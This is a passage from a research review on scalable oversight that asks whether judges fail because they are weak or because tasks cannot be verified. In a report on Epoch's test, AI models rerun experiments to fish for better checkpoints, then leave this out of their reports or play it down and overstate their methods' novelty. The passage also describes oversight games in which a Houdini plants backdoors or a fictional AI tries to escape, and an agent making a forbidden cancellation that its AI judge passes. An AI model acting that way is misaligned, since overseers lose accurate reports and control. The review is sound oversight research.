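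The story experiments make this selection explicit. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right without a time limit. Khan and colleagues also required that readers had rated the answer unambiguous. Even so, debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated the official answer as entirely debatable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%.

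Hiding a story from the judge also creates an unusually simple weakness, because the judge needs only the right passages and an adviser can quote them. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A judge who lacks surgical training has a harder problem, because quotations can't give her a skill that takes years to learn. Researchers can test this kind of gap with GPQA, a set of questions for specialists, but it too contains only questions whose answers specialists could agree on.

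Supporters of sandwiching reply that it lets researchers test oversight methods before anybody depends on them. Bowman and colleagues note that experts can catch the non-experts' mistakes during an experiment, before those mistakes do harm outside it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* points out that researchers can't instead test oversight on a task that nobody can score, because they couldn't tell whether the oversight worked.

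This is a good reason to run the experiments, and their failures are particularly useful. If a method can't help a layperson check answers that specialists already know, there is little reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer. Success is harder to generalize from. Researchers could test a method on judges with very different levels of skill, and if it helped all of them, it might also help the best experts supervise a slightly better model. But that argument covers stronger models only on questions that have answers, so it gives no reason to expect the method to work on a question that depends on values or on evidence that doesn't exist yet.

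*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* recommends explaining how a method makes up for the judge's weakness, then arguing that it would do so the same way on the real task. For example, someone judging a draft law may skip a clause, fail to foresee its effects, or misjudge whether those effects serve the law's purpose. An AI assistant could read every clause and predict the effects, but the judge would still have to decide whether they serve the law's purpose.

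The researchers tested this idea with simulated judges in a word game. Some judges skipped part of the evidence, while others consistently gave some of it too little weight. A second AI model that pointed out problems fully made up for the skipped evidence, and those judges were then right 91% of the time. It did not help the biased judges, who were right only 65% to 72% of the time. By the same reasoning, success with hidden stories is some evidence about other tasks where the judge lacks facts that somebody can show her, but not about tasks where the problem is her final judgement.

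Researchers could also include some questions without a correct answer in a sandwiching experiment, such as ones that still divide experts after discussion. A good oversight method should leave the judge uncertain about these questions. If debaters could regularly make her confident in whichever answer they defended better, her confidence on other questions would be poor evidence that those questions had answers. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, but all the questions they judged had passed the test for ambiguity.

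## Experiments that change or cross-check the AI judge

Researchers can hold the task fixed and change only the AI judge, by replacing it with another, giving it more information or asking it the same question many times. Doing this with people would be slow and expensive. If a stronger judge gets more items right, the weaker judge caused the failures on those items. If accuracy doesn't improve, the task may be uncheckable, but the judges may also be making the same mistakes, or the answer key may be wrong.

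Both patterns appear in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, which compared two small AI judges' scores with people's ratings. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, and LLaMA-3-8B's at only 0.03. Someone who had tried only LLaMA might have concluded that nobody could rate these answers reliably. On writing, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.16. Both models may be weak judges of writing, or the people may have disagreed about what good writing is. The study covered only 300 answers, so the figures for each subject are rough.

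*AgentJudgeBench*, a test of how well AI judges evaluate agents' use of software tools, also found a plateau: on hard requests, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy when they had no answer key. This looks like a limit set by the task, but structured rubrics improved the judges' alignment by up to 6.5 points, so some errors probably came from a lack of guidance on what to check.

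Different judges can also misjudge the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, with the verdicts of three language models on the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, while the researchers expected about 121. Faulty or debatable labels could explain some of this. However, physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors that the study sampled from HealthBench, so those 11 are more likely to be shared blind spots.

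### Judges who lack facts and judges who lack skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) varied both the judge and the kind of disadvantage it faced. The study used four AI judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also served as the adviser or debater. All of these models are now long out of date. The judges answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks.

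In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone saw the same material, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was ability. GPQA's difficult science questions were used twice, once with a hidden article that explained the answer and once without any article.

When an article was hidden from the judges, debate made them more accurate, though not as accurate as reading it themselves did. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate therefore seems to have been better at supplying missing facts than at making up for missing skill. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly responsible, because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to evaluate debates. If so, judges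 trained to evaluate debates might benefit more from them.

On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. With a single adviser, judges were just as convinced when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. A developer who trained the adviser on those verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. In a debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

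These experiments used AI judges as stand-ins for people, which may be misleading because a debate that fails to help an AI judge may still help a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand and found that people without expertise in the subject corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI judges did not.

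### How oversight changes with capability

With enough judges, researchers can plot a curve instead of comparing a few points. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch the other player, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Every model played both roles against many others and received a separate rating for each. The ratings are on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is:

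p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability, models can't play the game at all, so ratings are flat. Above that level, ratings rise in a straight line until models play as well as anyone can, and then they are flat again.

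They checked this with a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then leave the count between 17 and 20. The same logic applies to 11, 6 and 1. A model that can play this strategy gains nothing from being more intelligent, and the ratings leveled off roughly as expected.

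The four oversight games gave quite different results:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two debaters argue | Guards improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
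| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

The last column was calculated, not measured in games with that gap. The calculation assumes that a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on, for whatever number of steps works best. It also assumes that the straight lines continue.

Debate has by far the highest figure, at 51.7%, but that is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. To win Backdoor Code, a Houdini had to write a backdoor that both worked and escaped notice. More capable Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard, so the steeper curve isn't evidence that the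 checking became harder.

The rising Guard curves show that judge ability was a limit in these games. Flat curves are harder to interpret, because the model has two flat parts. On BoolQ, one of the question sets used for debate, ratings hardly changed with ability for either role. The judges might have been near the best possible performance or unable to use the debates. Wargames has a further difficulty, because the answer key was the opinion of another AI model, which narrated the story and decided whether the fictional system had escaped.

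### Giving the judge the answer

A more direct test is to give the judge the knowledge it may lack. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had AI judges grade answers to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Three analysts had labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges graded with no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a human expert. The researchers also knew which questions each judge could answer correctly on its own.

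The table shows how well GPT-4o, then a leading model, agreed with the analysts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The figures are Cohen's kappa.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own references helped its grading when they were right and probably hurt it when they were wrong. With a human-written reference, it graded nearly as well on the questions it couldn't answer as on those it could, so most of its failures on the hard questions came from lacking knowledge that someone else had. A good reference could also make up for a large difference in ability. When grading one answer at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own. But when comparing pairs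 of answers, GPT-4o still led, 0.64 to 0.56.

A reference answer also means that the judge only has to compare answers, not solve the problem first. The experiment therefore shows that the judge could recognise a match, but it doesn't show that the judge could have found the answer with more effort.

The analysts saw the same human-written references as the AI judge when they labeled the answers. A wrong reference would tend to lead both to the same mistake, which would raise the judge's score. Krumdick and colleagues had each finance reference checked at least twice, which makes this less likely. They also dropped the 13% of items on which the analysts reached no consensus or were unsure, so the results provide little evidence about ambiguous questions.

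A wrong reference answer can make a judge less accurate than having no reference. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3 because of a sign error. When the researchers deliberately gave judges wrong references, agreement with the analysts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no reference. Reference answers to unrelated questions did no such harm. So when a judge gets worse after receiving a reference, as sometimes happened in *AgentJudgeBench*, the cause may be a weak judge or a faulty reference.

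### Training the judge

Nobody can write a reference answer to a conceptual question, but people can rate arguments and train a judge on the ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B this way, using a few hundred critiques from LMCA, the dataset of philosophical and strategic arguments. They then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen, measuring how often and how badly its rankings differed from those of human experts.

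Three passes through the training data closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8. On one split of the data, the researchers trained for twelve passes instead, and the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. So about half of the original error disappeared without a larger model or any new facts about the topics.

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. On one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of the AI-written critiques that experts considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or higher out of 1, but only 10% of equally bad human ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Fluent, confident prose may have raised the untrained model's scores. However, the dataset's creators had used AI judges to filter the AI-written critiques, so these were somewhat more likely than average to fool an AI judge.

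The model might also have learned only to distrust a certain style. To test this, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the trained model kept its advantage. Translations into Mandarin gave mixed results after three passes, but after twelve the error was almost the same as in English. So the model hadn't just memorised the original wording.

These tests can't show whether the model learned to evaluate arguments or to predict the opinions of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques in LMCA. Without this training, Opus 4.8 matched the ratings more closely than the untrained Qwen did. This is somewhat reassuring, because that result would be surprising if the ratings mainly reflected Cooper's personal taste.

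### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these experiments score only the judge's verdict, not its reasons. Suppose a judge finds the real flaw in 60% of flawed solutions and rejects half of the rest on a vague suspicion. It rejects 80% overall, but a quarter of those rejections are luck. A new set of problems, or a model trained to avoid arousing suspicion, could eliminate the lucky rejections.

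Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets by collecting long solutions to questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, and having experts mark the errors. In one part, specialists wrote or revised deceptive solutions to 191 GPQA questions, trying to make each error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a search engine.

The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* tested models from 2024 and 2025. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. In the hardest test, each argument reached the right verdict on whether a computer program worked but gave faulty reasons for it. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument only 40% of the time. A judge apparently has less reason to check an argument's reasoning when its conclusion is correct.

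But scores for naming the error can understate skill, because the researchers compared each answer with a single expert's description, and a solution can have several faults. On the program arguments, human experts matched the recorded description only 26% of the time, so many of these items may have more than one acceptable answer. For the GPQA solutions, the researchers estimated a ceiling by showing OpenAI's o3 the correct and flawed solutions side by side. It agreed with the specialists about the first error only 79% of the time. The best model without that help scored 69%, so its real shortfall was probably closer to 10 points than to 31.

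The medical part shows how hard it can be to tell a weak judge from a wrong answer key. The researchers chose 319 exam questions, four fifths of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting questions that a model got wrong favours those with faulty keys. Two clinicians worked on each question, typically for about half an hour, with GPT-4's answer in front of them. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell which, so they left those questions out of their main results.

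Some of the clinicians' errors may have come from trusting GPT-4 too much. Before the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed, and the later questions may have been easier.

### Tests that need no answer key

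Some judge errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest tests repeat a question or reverse the order of two options, as Baig and colleagues did with the *TASTE* proposals. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges running at a fairly random setting repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

When a judge has to pick between two equally good answers, either choice is reasonable, so a changed verdict isn't always a serious mistake. Krumdick and colleagues allowed for this by counting a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers.

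Logical consistency is a more demanding test. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the three parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. One of its rules is:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

The probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability that the first is true. Suppose A is "people have free will" and B is "the laws of physics fix every choice in advance". A judge gives A a probability of 30% and gives A and B together 40%. Nobody knows whether people have free will, but these two numbers can't both be right. To follow the rule, the judge would have to change at least one of them by 5 percentage points or more.

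The judge could also have done better without learning anything about free will. A standard way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The table shows the total squared error for the judge's two answers, and for a consistent judge who says 35% to both.

| What is actually the case | Judge says 30% and 40% | Judge says 35% and 35% |
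|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| A is false | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The consistent answers have lower error in every case. This is why inconsistency proves that the judge has made an error even if we can't determine the correct answer.

The same approach works for questions of value, because ACCoRD also asks models to rank options. People with different values can reasonably rank three research projects differently. But a judge that ranks the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first isn't applying any fixed set of values.

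Ambiguity is the main exception. One copy of the model might take "free will" to mean the ability to act on one's own wishes, and another might take it to mean that a person could have chosen otherwise. Both answers could then be sensible, and the fault would lie in the question. Cooper and colleagues used AI models to write nearly 14,000 of these consistency tests, covering 18 types of rule, but the index counts only the 567 that they checked and approved by hand. In August 2026 the best models were still well short of perfect consistency, so some of their errors on conceptual questions evidently come from the models rather than the questions.

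Passing the tests proves much less, because a judge that gave every statement a probability of 50% would never break the rule about A and B. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, LLaMA gave the same score every time on 97% of answers, compared with 92% for Qwen, but LLaMA's scores were further from the human ratings.

### A consistent judge that approved forbidden actions

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a larger gap between consistency and correctness. The study used tau2-bench, which tests AI agents on serving simulated airline and shop customers. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Companies running real services usually have no correct state to compare against, so they often have an AI judge read the conversation instead.

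Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored them with both an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, and the benchmark's own scoring. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it.

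Both percentages are inflated because the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. A judge that passed conversations at random at that rate would give the same verdict on a second run more than 90% of the time and match the benchmark about 53% of the time. The judge's 56.2% match with the benchmark therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.07.

The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 conversations, without seeing any of the scores. With the sample weighted to represent all the conversations, the benchmark matched their labels 82% of the time and the judge 58%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were approvals of bad work.

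Im also tried a simple rule that uses no AI model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule matched the human task labels 77% of the time. It flagged all 11 conversations in the sample in which the agent had made a forbidden change, while GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. The rule detects exactly that, so it couldn't have missed any. It also uses one fact from the answer key that the judge didn't have. The rule doesn't check whether a change that was called for had the right content, so it missed 25 conversations where the agent made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

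The judge's failure is still informative, because the forbidden changes appeared in the record it was reading. Giving it the company's policy and the full conversation didn't help. With the policy, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol became stricter without getting better at telling good work from bad. It passed none of the 11, compared with 6 without the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered entirely correct.

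In another part of the study, Im had an AI model check each change before the agent made it. The checker repeatedly blocked a legitimate order because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The software had cut each message to 800 characters, and the status began at character 950. A more capable checker would have had the same problem, but a longer extract might have solved it. Im reported the fault but did not fix it or rerun the test.

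Judging whether the agent had followed company policy was harder for both the evaluators and the human labellers. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels 69% of the time, and the benchmark, the rule and GPT-4.1 mini, with or without the policy, all did worse. The two labellers also disagreed with each other, and their kappa was still only 0.31 after they met to agree on a clearer criterion and judged the conversations again. The evaluators may be weak on this question, but with labels this uncertain, even an excellent judge might have scored badly.

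## Judgements later checked against outcomes

When people can't agree on how to judge an item, waiting sometimes helps. A finished experiment or a better test may reveal the correct answer to a question that nobody could settle at the time. Researchers can then check the earlier judgements against that answer. If somebody with the same information reliably got such items right, the judges who got them wrong were weak. If nobody did, the items were probably unverifiable when the judges saw them.

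### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topics, spent about 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10. The table compares the papers' average scores with the average scores reviewers had earlier given the ideas alone.

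| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every scale beforehand but lower on all of them afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the steeper fall in the AI ideas' scores probably isn't. For the most part, an idea's early scores were only weakly related to its later ones.

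Part of the early reviewers' error was unavoidable, because they had to guess whether a method would work, which one of them wrote was "pretty hard to predict". But the later reviewers also complained that methods needed a lot of computing and had not been compared with well-known ones, and the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems. A careful reader could have noticed some of them in the proposals, so on those points the early reviewers were weak judges.

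The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. The early reviewers may have overrated the AI ideas' novelty, or the later ones may have marked it down because the results disappointed them. In the later reviews, the overall score correlated highly with every other score, so reviewers may not have judged each quality separately. The experiments gave reviewers better evidence, but the final scores were still opinions.

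In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave judges descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had performed better. They took the correct answers from published papers, counting a method as better if it scored higher on most of at least three benchmarks.

Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research, with five experts per pair and about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Individual experts matched the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. That baseline is higher than 50% because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

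The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. This system got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, only seven pairs more than the experts, so luck may explain some of the difference. The full test of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence, because the system scored 77% and each pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The descriptions and earlier literature therefore contained enough information to predict most of the results. The experts apparently failed to use it, and they were often misled when the more mathematically complex method failed.

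Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's o3 did only slightly better. Wen, Si and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its answers differed, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

The answer key is also weak because researchers usually publish a comparison when their own method won, so the system might have learned to recognise which method a paper was promoting. It was about as accurate when the older method won as when the newer one did, which counts against this explanation, but its creators say they can't rule out that it used superficial cues. They also tested it on 33 comparisons from the projects that Si and colleagues had organised, which hadn't been selected for success. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at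 least that well about one time in twelve.

### Citations, awards and journal rank

Some researchers check judgements about research against later signs of success, because most research isn't a contest between two methods on a standard benchmark. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models records from before a cutoff date, blocked their internet access and asked them to predict what came next. In separate tasks, the models predicted which of four papers from the same conference would receive the most citations, what award level a paper would reach, and which topics a professor would research next. Ye and colleagues call these outcomes "semi-verifiable", because anyone can look up a citation count but it is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality.

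Giving the models 50 steps instead of 15 raised their accuracy by 12 to 29 percentage points, so many of the failures at 15 steps came from too little time to search the records. Access to the records and to software tools raised accuracy by about 60 points on questions about professors and 10 on citations, but very little on awards. Either the records contained few clues about awards or the models couldn't use them. Ye and colleagues favour the first explanation, since award decisions are noisy. Correct predictions weren't always a sign of skill, since an AI judge that read the models' working noted luck or guessing in 43% of the successful runs.

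Models have also struggled to predict how fast papers gather citations. In one test, researchers ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by their citations per month over 15 months, then had models compare the papers' core ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 performed about equally poorly. When Gemini could read the introductions and methods, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often contained hints about the results.

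A model that can't predict citations may still be a good judge of ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, note that citations depend partly on a journal's prestige and on who the authors know. They used journal rank instead, and asked judges to read short research pitches and predict which of four journal tiers each study had appeared in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6% of the pitches. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, and a small model trained on 4,479 earlier examples reached 59.2%.

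The trained model evidently found a pattern in what journals publish, which may reflect quality or a preference for certain topics and theories. The editors who accepted the studies had also read the methods and results, which the pitches left out. The experts may therefore have failed because they had too little information or because they were poor at guessing a journal's choice. Gong and colleagues treat journal rank only as a proxy for the quality of the work.

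Later signals can also repeat the original judges' mistakes. Suppose reviewers overrate papers with complicated mathematics and give one of them an award. The award attracts readers, some of whom cite the paper. A judge with the same bias would correctly predict both the award and the citations, and would seem to have been right twice. Similarly, the early twentieth-century physician who infected his patients with typhoid seemed to be right about who would develop it because he was giving it to them.

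*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it, using reviewers' opinions as the correct answers. The researchers started with papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers agreed on whether the work was sound. They then used an AI model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. This gave them 1,099 proposals, 458 of which had low soundness scores.

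Twelve models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, approved an average of 74.0% of the low-scoring proposals and 91.8% of the high-scoring ones. When the researchers told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, these figures fell to 19.9% and 36.2%. The gap between them hardly changed, from about 18 points to 16, so the instruction mostly made the models stricter, not better at telling good designs from bad. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose gap grew from 25 points to 39, so with the ordinary instructions it had been approving designs that it could recognise as flawed.

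However, the ICLR reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't. A reviewer may give a lower soundness score because an experiment failed, or because of a fault that the plan didn't reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Hindsight is thus unlikely to explain most of the errors, though a single expert's opinion isn't a very reliable standard.

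### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, new tools have made many judgements much easier to verify. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with a machine-checkable proof, but about 45% of the papers in the release had code for the proof-checking software Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

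Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A part of the software called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. In complexity theory terms, a Lean proof is a certificate. Neither a persuasive style nor the author's reputation can influence the kernel.

But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition is accidentally so strict that nothing satisfies it, any claim about the things it defines is true, and Lean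 will accept a proof of it.

Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes would have made it false.

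Some code in OpenAI's release proves less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of those papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean checked the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked something could easily have assumed it did.

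Running the check can also take a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory trying to compile it, but a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory succeeded. The kernel can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now includes four additional kernels so that people can check a proof several times. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the new kernel isn't entirely independent of the official one.

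These remaining doubts are small compared with those about an unchecked proof hundreds of pages long. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Kevin Buzzard, who introduces the post, suspects he wouldn't have believed this in 2024. The rules of proof haven't changed since then, but checking takes much less effort, so proofs that no available referee had the patience to check can now be checked.

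Mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting or worth formalising. They also have to judge whether and how to formalise mathematics on a large scale, which another proof can't settle. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, broadly favour a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

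### A measured gain and two misleading reports

Machine learning experiments provide evidence that is weaker than a proof but stronger than an opinion. Anyone can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score, but a good score isn't always due to the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with those of SDPO, a method published too recently for either model to have learned about it.

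Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When the researchers accounted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from the best results. If a method does nothing but its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left its reruns out. Both models also described their methods in the reports as newer than they were.

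A judge who read only the reports would have had little chance of discovering this. The Epoch researchers could because they had the models' notes, the results of every run, and a known method to compare with. So the claims were checkable, but only by a judge with the right records. Companies that want people to oversee AI research can make those people stronger judges by keeping these records and giving them access.

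### Outcomes that come late, or never

Checking judgements against outcomes takes a lot of work. The 43 projects that Si and colleagues organised took about 4,400 hours, even though people had deliberately kept the ideas small enough to finish in three months. A developer who trains a model on millions of judgements can't check many of them this way. It is more realistic to check a sample and use it to estimate how often the judges are wrong.

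That sample is rarely representative. Si and colleagues began with 66 researchers, and 23 didn't complete their projects, one of them because the assigned idea was too vague. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems and posted 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Nobody can tell from these figures whether the remaining problems are much harder or just needed another attempt. The judges can also distort the sample. If a laboratory runs only the experiments its reviewers like, it will discover some of the bad ideas they approved but none of the good ones they rejected.

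Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose a judge knows that one method has a 70% chance of beating another. She should choose it, but 30% of the time she will be wrong without having made a mistake. Over 45 such pairs, luck alone could move her score between about 25 and 38 correct choices. One wrong choice is therefore poor evidence of a weak judge, and a low score over many pairs may only mean that the methods were closely matched.

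A result also depends on who does the work. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably covered SDPO, tried the method in Epoch's test but abandoned it after several negative experiments. SDPO works, so a judge who had recommended it would have been right about the method even though this attempt failed.

Even a clear and correct prediction cannot be checked if the event that would test it never happens. For example, a researcher may predict that a safety technique would fail on a model with a particular design, but nobody ever builds that model.

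## Proposals for measuring verifiability directly

Developers often have to decide which tasks people can oversee before the outcomes of those tasks are known. Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to score a task's verifiability in advance. Such a score could be more precise than calling a task crisp or fuzzy, and it does not have to depend on how often raters agree or how well a few recorded cues predict an outcome.

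If a verifiability score would change with a different judge on the same task, a low score may only mean that the judge is weak. Such a score is fine if it comes with a description of the judge, but misleading if people read it as a property of the task alone.

### Rating scales

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task easy to verify:

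- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: a judge can check many solutions at the same time.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

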